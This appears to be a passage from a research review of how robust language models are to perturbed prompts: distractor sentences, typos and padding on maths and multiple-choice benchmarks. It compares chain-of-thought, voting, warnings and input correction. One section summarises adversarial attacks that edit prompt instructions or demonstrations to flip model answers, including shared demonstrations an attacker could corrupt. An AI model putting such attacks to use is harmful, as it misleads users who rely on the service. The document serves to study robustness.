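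The temperature also differed, at 0 for the single answers and 0.7 for the 20 samples. Extra randomness alone seems unlikely to have raised accuracy this much, so the vote probably caused most of the gain.

Despite these averages, even the best combination of prompting method and voting answered every altered version correctly for fewer than half of the problems. By this stricter standard, which Shi and colleagues also used, code-davinci-002 solved 6% of the problems under chain-of-thought (30% with voting), 18% under least-to-most (45% with voting), 5% under program-of-thought (13% with voting) and 1% under zero-shot chain-of-thought, with or without voting.

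The standard is strict because the sample contains an average of 40 versions of each problem. If a model solved each version 93.4% of the time and its failures fell at random, it would solve all 40 versions of only about 7% of the problems. Least-to-most with voting reached 45%, so the failures must have clustered in certain problems. The standard can also change which method ranks higher. With text-davinci-003, least-to-most did better than chain-of-thought on average, but it solved every version of only 5% of the problems, compared with 9% for chain-of-thought.

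### Altered questions or harder ones?

*GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of alterations. GPT-4 rewrote each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K in eight ways, and human annotators checked the results and revised about 19% of them. In the library problem, three of the eight alterations would change the numbers to others with the same number of digits, to numbers with more digits, or to decimals and fractions. The rest would reword the problem, add irrelevant information, add a step ("The librarian then buys 25 more books"), reverse the problem ("50 books remain. How many did readers borrow?") or remove a necessary fact ("Readers borrow some of the books").

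The team tested 25 models on the full set, then compared prompting methods on a random subset of 120 originals and their 960 altered versions. This comparison covered GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, LLaMA-2-70B and MAmmoTH-70B, a version of LLaMA-2 with further training in mathematics. The first three did best with a form of chain-of-thought prompting whose eight demonstrations have especially long solutions, and worst with program-of-thought prompting. The choice of method made little difference to MAmmoTH. With every method, accuracy on at least one kind of altered question remained below accuracy on the originals.

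For GPT-3.5-Turbo, Li and colleagues published enough figures to calculate the drops. One of the methods is their own compositional prompt, which has the model list the facts in the problem, then repeatedly set a small goal, work it out and check whether it has reached the answer. Self-consistency here means taking a vote among five answers.

| Method | Original | Altered | Drop, all eight kinds | Drop, six kinds |
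|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 74.2% | 62.9% | 11.3 points | 5.6 points |
| Least-to-most | 74.2% | 62.6% | 11.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Compositional | 76.7% | 65.5% | 11.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Chain-of-thought, self-consistency | 76.7% | 66.9% | 9.8 points | 4.0 points |
| Compositional, self-consistency | 80.0% | 69.5% | 10.5 points | 4.9 points |

Averaged over all eight kinds of alteration, the drops range from 9.8 to 11.6 points. (The last row's published average appears to be an error, since its eight scores average 70.9%, which would make the drop 9.1.) These results are consistent with equal gaps across prompts, but the test was too small to rule out differences large enough to matter. With 120 originals, an accuracy of 74% has a standard error of about 4 points, and each question accounts for 0.8 points. The compositional prompt's lead over chain-of-thought on the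 originals is three questions.

They are also much less favourable to voting than the GSM-IC results. On questions with an inserted distractor, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 63.3% with a single chain of thought and 61.7% with the vote, while the vote raised its score on the original questions. The drop from adding a distractor therefore grew from 10.8 to 15.0 points. This change comes from only a few questions, so it doesn't show that voting does harm. The two experiments also used different models, distractors and numbers of votes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the large improvement in GSM-IC would recur elsewhere.

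The last column of the table leaves out two kinds of alteration whose place in a robustness test is debatable. Adding an operation makes a problem longer by definition, and removing a needed fact changes the correct response from a number to a statement that the problem has no answer. Under chain-of-thought, these two kinds account for 63% of the total drop, and the drop halves without them.

Leaving out the questions with a missing fact also changes the result for the compositional prompt, which then has the largest drop of the five. Its advantage on altered questions came mostly from the missing-fact questions, where GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 54.2% with it and 40.8% with ordinary chain-of-thought. The prompt tells the model to answer "None" if there is no valid answer and warns about irrelevant distractions, so it is partly a targeted prompt. Its success with missing facts may come more from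 the "None" instruction than from solving problems one goal at a time.

Li and colleagues respond to the worry that the altered questions are harder by noting that people have no trouble with them. Qualified annotators answered 50 of the originals and all their altered versions, and scored 96.77% on the originals and 98.75% on the altered questions. This shows that the altered questions are fair and that a competent solver can answer them. It is weaker evidence that they are no harder, because scores so close to 100% could hide a difference in difficulty. A graduate who can solve a four-step school problem can usually solve a five-step one too. The team also recorded how long each answer took, which would be a more sensitive measure.

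A rough calculation suggests that length is only part of the explanation. Suppose the original problems take four steps, and a model that solves 74.2% of them is equally reliable at each step. It would get each step right 92.8% of the time, and a fifth step would lower its score by 5 points, to about 69%. Adding an operation actually lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by 23 points under chain-of-thought. Some of the added operations may take several steps or combine badly with the existing ones, but the model seems to have struggled with more than the extra arithmetic.

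### Multiple-choice tests and code

Most other subjects don't involve arithmetic, and for these the broadest set of results comes from Romanou and colleagues. They altered six multiple-choice tests, covering general knowledge, school and graduate science, common misconceptions, mathematics and logic. Their models include Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025. The zero-shot drops, in percentage points, show how much depends on the kind of alteration:

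| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding here means five spaces, quotation marks or blank lines at each end of the text. The added context includes a persona or an emotional phrase. Word-level noise hurt the large commercial models about as much as the small open ones. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's paraphrase may even make a question easier by using more standard language.

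Each figure is the drop under the most harmful alteration in its group. Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points when the team inserted runs of extra spaces, but its average loss across the six kinds of word-level noise was 3.2 points. The noise is also heavier than in most people's typing. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo.

For the six open models, Romanou and colleagues repeated the tests with few-shot prompts. The drops for typos and for padding with quotation marks, again in points, were:

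| Model | Typos, zero-shot | Typos, few-shot | Quotation marks, zero-shot | Quotation marks, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 18.3 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 8.8 | 16.5 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 5.9 | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 5.9 | 21.6 | 22.5 |

Few-shot demonstrations didn't close the gap for any model. They narrowed it slightly for Llama 3.3 70B, left it almost unchanged for Qwen3-4B, and added more than 10 points to Qwen3-32B's drop for typos and to Qwen3-8B's drop for quotation marks. Averaging over the six models hides most of these differences. The average drop for typos was 8.2 points with zero-shot prompts and 9.0 with few-shot prompts, but Qwen3-32B's drop more than doubled with few-shot prompts.

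For Llama 3.1 8B, the comparison again depends on whether the drop is measured in points or relative to the original accuracy. Quotation marks lowered its accuracy by about 22 points under either prompt. But its accuracy on the original questions was 43.5% with the zero-shot prompt and 33.1% with the few-shot prompt, so the relative drop rose from 50% to 68%.

With quotation marks and a few-shot prompt, the same model scored 10.7%, which is worse than random guessing on questions with four or five options. Romanou and colleagues' program reads an answer only if the model puts it between special tags, so many of the replies probably contained no answer the program could read. If so, part of the gap exists because the padding disrupted the format of the reply rather than the choice of answer.

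Code shows a similar problem in an extreme form. On HumanEval, where a model has to complete short programs, word-level noise cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the noise into their programs. If the prompt splits "number" into "numbe r", the completed program may contain "numbe r" too, and it won't run even if its logic is right. These are zero-shot results, so they don't show whether demonstrations or chain-of-thought would prevent the copying. A demonstration that turned a noisy request into clean code might well help, but it would be designed for the noise, unlike an ordinary few-shot prompt. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) tests a similarly targeted strategy on reasoning tasks, where character-level noise sharply lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy, and reports that the strategy reduced the loss.

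### Adding chain-of-thought

Romanou and colleagues tested whether reasoning protects a model from noise by giving Opus 4.5 the six multiple-choice tests with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. The word-level noise consisted of typos, extra spaces, and the deletion of common words such as "of" and "the". Without chain-of-thought, noise lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%, a drop of 2.79 points. With chain-of-thought, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a drop of 2.38 points. Chain-of-thought improved accuracy by at least a point on both the original and the noisy questions, but narrowed the gap between them by only 0.41 points. Romanou and colleagues call this a 17% reduction, but 0.41 is 15% of the original 2.79.

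Even this small effect depends on the scale used to measure it. In log-odds, the drop is 0.33 without chain-of-thought and 0.32 with it, so the prompt made almost no difference to robustness on that scale.

The team also fitted a regression that allows for differences between tests and between kinds of noise. The estimated narrowing is 0.8 points, with a standard error of 0.3 and a 90% interval from about 0.3 to 1.3 points, and is statistically significant (p = 0.005). By this estimate, chain-of-thought probably makes Opus 4.5 more robust to noise, but it removes less than half of the drop.

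The experiment has two limitations. First, Romanou and colleagues excluded any question for which they couldn't read an answer under one of the prompts. If noise makes replies harder to read, this would have removed some of the failures, which may partly explain why the drops are smaller than Opus 4.5's drops of 4 to 6.5 points for the same kinds of noise in the main results. The other possible reason is that this analysis pools all the questions, so the largest tests count for most, while the main results weight each test equally. Second, the prompts may differ less than their names suggest, because the standard instruction for the multiple-choice tests already allows models to do "any reasoning" before they answer.

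In a newer experiment on school mathematics, *GSM-Plus-BN*, Paul, Karim and colleagues (2026) translated GSM-Plus into Bangla and gave 1,000 original and 8,000 altered questions to six open models. They used a standard prompt, which simply asks for a solution, and a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt. Their summary shows a much larger effect from chain-of-thought, with the gap narrowing for all six models, but most of the gaps it lists don't follow from the accuracies they published. For GPT-OSS-120B, the summary shows the gap narrowing from 20.2 to 14.7 points, whereas the accuracies give a gap that widens from 12.4 to 17.1.

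The first two columns of figures below show the average drop in accuracy from the original questions to the altered ones, in percentage points, recalculated from the accuracies with equal weight for each of the eight kinds of alteration. The last two columns show the drop from the reworded questions, rather than the originals, to the other seven kinds.

| Model | From originals, standard | From originals, chain-of-thought | From reworded, standard | From reworded, chain-of-thought |
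|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6 | 11.9 | 17.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.3 | 12.7 | 13.5 | 13.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.5 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 13.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24.1 | 15.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4 | 17.1 | 16.2 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −17.4 | 21.0 | 18.4 | 24.9 |

When the gap is measured from accuracy on the original questions, chain-of-thought narrows it in four of the six models, by between 8 and 22 points, mainly because the models did worse on the originals. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the originals fell from 90.2% to 66.9%, while its average on the altered questions fell only from 56.6% to 55.0%. Its gap therefore became much smaller even though it got more answers wrong on both kinds of question. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout improved on the altered questions, by 3.9 and 2.5 points, but most of their narrowing also came from lower scores on the originals.

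The standard prompt's scores on the original questions are doubtful. Qwen3-32B solved 14.0% of the originals but 47.5% of the reworded versions, which ask for the same answers in different words. Llama 3.1 8B solved 90.2% of the originals but only 71.9% of the reworded versions. Under chain-of-thought, the two scores were within about 2 points of each other for every model. Rewording also made little difference to most models in the English version of GSM-Plus. It seems more likely that something went wrong in producing or scoring the models' answers to the originals under the standard prompt than that rewording helped one model by 34 points and hurt another by 18.

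The reworded questions are therefore a useful second baseline. They come from the same problems, and their scores look plausible under both prompts for every model except Qwen3-32B. For the other five models, the drops from this baseline differ by at most 2.3 points between the two prompts. Llama 3.3 70B, which seemed to lose almost half of its gap, drops 13.5 points with the standard prompt and 13.3 with chain-of-thought. A small difference is expected for the GPT-OSS models, which are reasoning models, but the gaps also hardly changed for the Llama models, which are not.

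## Changing the instructions and the demonstrations

An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt asks for reasoning steps but doesn't indicate that a question might contain a typo or an irrelevant sentence. A targeted prompt does, either by warning the model or by showing it how to handle the perturbation. If accuracy on the altered questions then rises, the model probably had some ability that it wasn't using before. Prompts can also make performance worse, because instructions and demonstrations can contain errors too.

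### Warning the model about irrelevant sentences

Shi and colleagues tried both kinds of help on their GSM-IC problems. One prompt had an extra instruction telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information. Another kept the ordinary instruction but put an irrelevant sentence into the demonstration, whose worked solution made no use of it. They also combined the two. With code-davinci-002 and chain-of-thought prompting, the results were:

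| Prompt | Accuracy on altered questions | Drop from 95.0% | Share of the drop removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.4% | 22.6 points | |
| With the instruction | 77.8% | 17.2 points | 24% |
| With a distractor in the demonstration | 76.8% | 18.2 points | 19% |
| With both | 78.1% | 16.9 points | 25% |

The 95.0% is the ordinary prompt's score on the original questions, so the last two columns don't show the gap under each of the other prompts.

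The instruction alone gained 5.4 points, the demonstration alone gained 4.4, and the two together gained 5.7. If they had fixed different errors, the combined gain would have been nearly 10 points, so they probably gave the model much the same information, that some sentences don't matter. Most of the errors remained, so the main difficulty was something else, perhaps working out which sentences those were. Voting had removed about two-thirds of the drop without warning the model about irrelevant sentences, so unsteady reasoning seems to have caused more of the failures than the lack of a warning did.

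More demonstrations didn't reliably help either. Shi and colleagues compared the ordinary prompt, which shows one two-step problem, to a prompt that shows four problems, some with longer solutions. The four demonstrations improved results on ordinary GSM8K problems but worsened them on the altered problems that take more than two steps. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model was overfitting to the demonstrations, following their particular patterns too closely.

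That comparison doesn't quite measure a robustness gap, because the original and altered questions are not matched. The original questions came from GSM8K's general development set, while the altered ones all came from the 100 problems that Shi and colleagues selected for GSM-IC. Those 100 problems may suit the single demonstration better. Running both prompts on the same 100 problems without the irrelevant sentences would test this.

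### The kiwi problem

The best-known evidence that demonstrations don't help comes from a team at Apple. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. For one version of the test, GSM-NoOp, they added a remark that sounds relevant but has no effect on the answer. ("No-op" is a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.)

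In their main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has, and the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller ones still count. Both o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and the much smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

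All the models saw eight ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations, and all of them did much worse once the remarks were there:

| Model | Without the remark | With the remark | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 points |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 points |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 points |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 points |

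These models are now old, and their scores matter mainly as background to the next experiment, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the demonstrations. In one test, all eight demonstrations were versions of the question the model was about to answer, with different numbers and without the remark. For the library problem, the model would see eight solved problems about shelves, books and loans, then a ninth to solve that also mentions the daughter's 12 books. In the other test, the demonstrations were eight different problems that contained useless remarks, with solutions that ignored them.

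Neither set of demonstrations meaningfully improved the scores of the models the paper focuses on. With eight versions of the same question, their scores stayed within the normal variation between test sets. With eight distractor problems, Llama-3-8B scored the same as before and Phi-3 slightly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the failures point to deeper problems in the models' reasoning, which demonstrations cannot reduce.

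Mirzadeh and colleagues found that some models that were much weaker on the ordinary problems did far better when they saw eight versions of the same question. The researchers call this exception very notable but don't explain it. At the least, their conclusion is too broad, since demonstrations did help some models.

The weaker models may not have learned to recognise a useless remark. The eight demonstrations supply every step of the solution, so a model could copy the steps, put in the new numbers and get the right answer without considering the remark. This also makes the stronger models' failure harder to interpret. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that language models match patterns instead of reasoning, but matching the pattern in the demonstrations would have given the right answer. The stronger models departed from that pattern because of the remark. They may have reasonably inferred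 that the remark mattered, because a detail that is missing from eight versions of a problem and appears in the ninth looks deliberate.

The distractor demonstrations are a better test of whether a model can learn to ignore such remarks, because their solutions ignore them. But the paper reports this result for only two models, both small. The result also conflicts mildly with GSM-IC, where a demonstration of the same kind improved code-davinci-002's performance by 4.4 points. The remarks in GSM-NoOp may be harder to dismiss, since many of them qualify a quantity that the solution needs, such as Sunday's kiwis. Irrelevant text hardly affected o1-preview in another experiment, by Chatziveroglou and colleagues, according to *Irrelevant input causes LLM failures* on the news site The Decoder. The same model lost 15 points on GSM-NoOp, so the type of distractor seems to matter a great deal.

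The prompt for these experiments tells the model to solve the problems step by step as an expert and does not warn it about useless information. The main GSM-NoOp results therefore do not show whether a one-sentence warning would have worked better than eight demonstrations.

### Newer models and ambiguous remarks

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the kiwi-style test in March with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. With these questions and the usual eight demonstrations, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original paper.

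GPT-5.5 then checked whether each remark was irrelevant and passed only 117 of the 945. One rejected remark said that a review had found some of a basketball player's three-point baskets to be worth two points, which could well change his total. One that passed said that some of the boys in a problem were brothers of some of the girls. On the questions whose remarks passed, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these drops was statistically significant. Opus 4.6 also checked the remarks and passed about three times as many, and again the drops were not significant.

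This suggests that much of the original drop came from remarks that a reasonable person might take into account. However, 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points. The check may also have removed remarks that were fair but tempting and kept the ones that are easiest to ignore, such as the one about brothers.

Ambiguity doesn't explain every failure from 2024 either. In one GSM-NoOp problem, the task is to work out what Liam should pay now for some school supplies, and the text includes the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The listed prices add up to $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, although the question is plainly about today's prices.

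When a remark is ambiguous, a warning that "some details are irrelevant" could raise a model's accuracy by clarifying the question. A person asked about Oliver's kiwis, for example, might wonder whether the small ones count, and the warning would settle that. An improvement of this kind would reveal little about how well the model reasons.

### Separating the cleaning from the solving

Another approach is to have the model deal with the perturbation before solving the problem. This is more likely to work if the model can recognise the perturbation when asked. *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this ability on GSMIR, a set of school problems containing irrelevant information. The prompt asked whether a problem contained irrelevant information and, if so, what it was. With the best version of the prompt, the model correctly identified the irrelevant information 74.9%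 of the time.

The model could often identify a distractor when that was its only task, so the paper's proposed method has it analyse the problem and filter out irrelevant information before solving it. According to The Decoder's article *New prompting method can help improve LLM reasoning skills*, the method missed about 15% of the irrelevant information, but more than half of what it missed was too weak to affect the answer. It wrongly discarded relevant information in 2.2% of cases. The experiments used only GPT-3.5 and problems with a single distractor, so they don't show how well filtering works on a long, untidy message from a real user.

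*How Much Do Prompting Methods Help LLMs on Quantitative Reasoning* (Song and Tavanapong, 2024) compared general and targeted methods on one set of questions. Irrelevant information lowered the average accuracy of an old version of ChatGPT by more than 12% under each of four general methods, including chain-of-thought and least-to-most. The loss was about 1.9% under the paper's own method, which aims to reduce the effect of such noise. This is a much better result than a warning achieved on GSM-IC, though the questions and the model were different.

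The benefit also appears in more recent work, but its size varies widely. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-Noise*, altered school problems to imitate real users' messages. Prompting models to refine the input before reasoning about it raised accuracy by 2% to 12%. The noise hurt open models such as Llama and Qwen more than commercial models, which leaves less lost accuracy for a refining prompt to recover in the commercial ones.

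*Robustness of Prompting* gives the most detailed results for this approach. Its method, RoP, works in several steps:

1. GPT-4o alters some training questions and then writes an instruction for turning altered questions back into the originals.
2. A model uses this instruction, along with examples of altered and original questions, to correct each test question.
3. GPT-4o writes a second instruction, based on corrected questions and their answers.
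4. The model under test answers the corrected question using the second instruction.

The table shows GPT-3.5-Turbo's average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. With an ordinary prompt and unaltered questions, it scored 84.3%.

| Alteration | Ordinary prompt | Chain-of-thought | RoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or wrong letters | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
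| Neighbouring words swapped | 78.4% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| Words replaced by homophones | 72.2% | 79.0% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant information | 58.9% | 58.4% | 74.0% |

Irrelevant information caused by far the largest loss, 25 points. Chain-of-thought recovered none of it, while RoP recovered 15 points. For the other alterations, chain-of-thought recovered between a quarter and nearly 60% of the loss, and RoP recovered up to 3 points more.

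The paper calculates every drop from the 84.3% that the ordinary prompt scored on clean questions, which makes the other prompts look more robust than they may be. On MultiArith, one of the six sets, chain-of-thought scored 96.3% on questions with scrambled letters, while the ordinary prompt scored 90.5% on clean ones. Chain-of-thought evidently makes GPT-3.5-Turbo better at these problems, so it would probably have scored higher on the clean questions too. The gap under chain-of-thought or RoP can't be calculated without their scores on clean questions, which are missing.

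When a single prompt told GPT-3.5-Turbo to correct the errors in a question and answer it, the model did no better than with the ordinary prompt in five of six comparisons. Correcting the question in a separate step improved accuracy in all six. On GSM8K, for instance, scrambled letters reduced accuracy from 75.7% to 69.1%. The combined prompt left it at 69.1%, while separate correction raised it to 73.8%.

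But when correction is a separate step, the recovery may depend partly on which model does the correcting. The paper names GPT-4o as one model that could do it. If GPT-4o corrected the questions and GPT-3.5-Turbo answered them, the recovery partly reflects GPT-4o's ability to read damaged text. When GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced GPT-4o in writing the instructions, the average gain on questions with scrambled letters was almost as large, at 6.8 points instead of 7.7 across three tests. On GSM8K problems with irrelevant information, however, the gain shrank from 9.8 points to 4.2. A weaker model may be good enough to correct spelling but not to decide which facts matter.

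A simple dictionary-based spellchecker, which contains no language model, improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy in five of six comparisons on misspelled questions, though by less than RoP. In the sixth, it lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4%, possibly because it "corrected" words that the problem needed. The five improvements suggest that at least some of the model's failures came from misreading the question rather than from being unable to solve it.

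For stronger models, there was less to recover. These are the results for irrelevant information on AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems:

| Model | Clean, ordinary prompt | Altered, ordinary prompt | Altered, RoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 70.9% | 78.0% |
| o1-mini | 83.5% | 80.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 85.4% | 80.7% | 81.5% |

RoP recovered most of GPT-4o's loss but made almost no difference to the two reasoning models. The test has 254 questions, of which o3-mini gained two and o1-mini lost one.

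The same experiment also shows that an instruction can greatly reduce accuracy. Automatic Prompt Engineer is an older method that has a language model write several instructions and keeps the one that performs best. With an instruction from this method, o3-mini's accuracy on the altered questions fell to 50.8% and o1-mini's to 48.0%. The irrelevant information had lowered these models' accuracy by 3 to 5 points under the ordinary prompt, and the new instruction lowered it by about 30 more.

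### Errors in the instruction

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues ran their seven attacks on instructions against six models, using 13 datasets for tasks including sentiment analysis, translation and mathematics. The results are now mainly of historical interest. The two attacks that replaced words with synonyms or similar words did the most harm, with average relative performance drops of 31% and 33%. Typos caused drops of 17% and 21%, and irrelevant additions caused drops of 11% and 12%.

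They ran these attacks on zero-shot prompts and on few-shot prompts with three demonstrations. The average relative drop was about 33% for zero-shot prompts and 21% for few-shot prompts, and it was smaller with few-shot prompts on nearly every dataset. On mathematics problems, for example, the drop was 33% with a zero-shot prompt that described the task and 16% with its few-shot version.

This seems to conflict with Romanou and colleagues' finding that few-shot prompts did not, on average, reduce the harm from typos. The difference is that Zhu's team damaged the instruction and left the demonstrations intact. If typos obscure "classify this review as positive or negative", three correctly labeled reviews still make the task clear. Demonstrations can make up for a damaged instruction because they contain much of the same information, but they can't make up for errors in the question, which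 they don't contain.

The sizes of these drops are less certain than their direction. For each kind of prompt, the team attacked the three best performers out of ten, which can inflate the drops. Some edits also changed the meaning of the instruction, although the team reached similar conclusions after removing edits that people judged unacceptable. GPT-4's average drop of 8% may be too low because the team reused edits designed for ChatGPT, since running a new search on GPT-4 was too expensive. They did not test chain-of-thought prompts.

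A longer prompt has more parts that can be attacked, and some are more sensitive than others. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) separately attacked the role, the main directive, additional information, formatting rules and examples, on tasks that included writing code. For GPT-4o, the attacks' success rate ranged from below 50% to above 99% depending on the component, the kind of edit and the task, a spread that an average over whole prompts would hide.

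### Corrupted demonstrations

Demonstrations can protect against errors in the instruction, but they are also extra text that someone can corrupt. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, edited only the demonstrations in the prompt. Their program tries inserting, deleting and swapping characters and replacing words, and keeps the edits that push the model furthest from the right answer. Each edited demonstration must stay similar to the original.

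These results are for LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on three tests. The model sorts encyclopedia entries by topic in DBpedia, judges whether a film review is positive in SST-2, and sorts questions by type in TREC. The success rate is the share of correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones.

| Test | Demonstrations | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
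| DBpedia | 1 | 71.0% | 28.8% | 59% |
| DBpedia | 8 | 77.8% | 1.8% | 98% |
| TREC | 1 | 53.4% | 31.0% | 42% |
| TREC | 8 | 58.4% | 5.4% | 91% |
| SST-2 | 1 | 69.0% | 40.0% | 42% |
| SST-2 | 8 | 92.2% | 40.2% | 56% |

The attack succeeded more often with eight demonstrations than with one on all three tests. On DBpedia and TREC, the model got far more answers wrong under attack with eight demonstrations. On SST-2, its accuracy under attack was about 40% with either number. The success rate there was higher with eight demonstrations only because accuracy before the attack was higher, so the drop to 40% was larger.

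The attacker could also change more text in the longer prompts, because the limit on changes applies to each demonstration separately. A prompt with eight demonstrations gives it about eight times as much text to edit as a prompt with one. Allowing the same total number of edits in both prompts would show whether extra demonstrations make a model more fragile or just give the attacker more text to change. If only one of the eight were corrupted, the other seven might well protect the model.

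In this basic attack, the program adapts its edits to a single question, which an attacker usually can't see in advance. The team also searched for edits that worked on several questions at once and tried them on new ones. On DBpedia, these edits had a 72% success rate. If a service puts the same demonstrations before every user's question, one corrupted set could affect all of them. An attacker would still need a way to change the demonstrations, which might be possible if the service took them from a collection that outsiders could edit.

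Demonstrations can also cause problems when they contain no errors and no attacker is involved. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reviews earlier work in which reordering the demonstrations caused large swings in accuracy, and the best order for one model often didn't suit another. It also covers work in which formatting changes alone moved scores by up to 76 points on some tasks.

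This kind of prompt sensitivity makes robustness gaps harder to measure, since a gap may appear under one format and not another. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined the performance drops that occur when a problem's names and numbers change. Eight models had a significant drop under the original prompt, but for five of them the drop was not significant under any of four other prompts. The original prompt may have caused those five drops, although a drop can also lose significance while staying about the same size.

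Several methods can make results depend less on format, some by training the model further and others by working within the prompt. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared four of these methods on eight models and 52 tasks, and tested whether each still worked when the test conditions changed. Prompts that warn about irrelevant sentences or typos need the same check, since a prompt that helps with one kind of distractor may not help with another.

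### Whether a warning is a fair test

The part of a gap that a warning closes is a lower bound on what warnings can close, because better wording might close more. The remaining gap is harder to interpret. The model may lack an ability, the warning may be badly written, or the altered questions may be ambiguous in a way the warning didn't resolve.

If the test is meant to measure whether a model can ignore irrelevant information at all, almost any help is fair, including eight solved versions of the same question. But the result is more like an upper estimate of how the model would do in ordinary use, because someone who knew that the sentence about the librarian's daughter was irrelevant would usually leave it out.

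A general warning, like the instruction in GSM-IC, is more realistic because a developer can put it in front of every question without knowing which ones contain a distractor. RoP had an advantage because its correction instruction was built from examples altered in the same ways as the test questions. A developer may know that users make typos, but probably won't have matching examples for every kind of mistake. A harder test of RoP would be to build the instruction from misspelled questions and then try it on questions with irrelevant sentences.

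A general warning also applies to questions that don't need it, and it can lower accuracy on them. Suppose that one question in 20 contains an irrelevant sentence, and that the warning raises accuracy on those questions by 5.4 points, as it did on GSM-IC. That alone raises overall accuracy by 0.27 points, which a drop of about 0.3 points on the other 19 questions would cancel. Losses of this size are quite possible. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, *Robustness of Prompting* found that RoP lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on questions with irrelevant information from 74.8% to 70.8%, even though RoP is meant to help with such questions.

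A fair test of ordinary use should therefore put the same warning before every question and include some questions in which the extra sentence changes the answer. In the library problem, the answer should stay at 50 when the librarian's daughter owns 12 books and change to 62 when a reader returns 12 books. A model that answers 50 both times has started ignoring extra sentences even when they are relevant.

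## Step-by-step reasoning and larger reasoning budgets

Writing out steps can help a model detect a problem in the question, but it also creates more places to make a mistake. In the library problem, a model that has written "90 − 40 = 50" may identify the daughter's 12 books as irrelevant, or it may add "50 + 12 = 62" and base the rest of its answer on 62. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

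### A theory of how a perturbation travels

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, treat a chain of thought as one calculation repeated many times. They represent the whole question as a list of numbers, or vector, *x*, and the state of the reasoning after step *k* as another vector, *h*ₖ. A function *f* produces each state from the previous state and the question:

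$$h_1 = f(0, x), \qquad h_k = f(h_{k-1}, x)$$

A perturbation *δ* changes the question from *x* to *x* + *δ*, which also changes the states. The change in the state after the last step, *ε*ₖ with *k* = *K*, matters because it will alter the answer if it is large enough.

The main assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which means that a change in the inputs of *f* can change its output by no more than a fixed multiple:

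$$\|f(h, x) - f(h', x')\| \le \gamma\|h - h'\| + C\|x - x'\|$$

The double bars give the size of a vector. The constant *γ* limits how much of a disturbance in one state carries over to the next, and *C* limits how much of a disturbance in the question enters at each step. Wang and colleagues also assume that *γ* is below 1, so old disturbances fade. From this they derive an upper bound:

$$\|\varepsilon_K\| \le \left(A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\left(1-\gamma^K\right)\right)\|\delta\|$$

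Here *A* is the largest change in the first state per unit of perturbation. The term with *A* shrinks as the number of steps *K* increases, but the other term grows because the altered question is still in the prompt and disturbs every new step.

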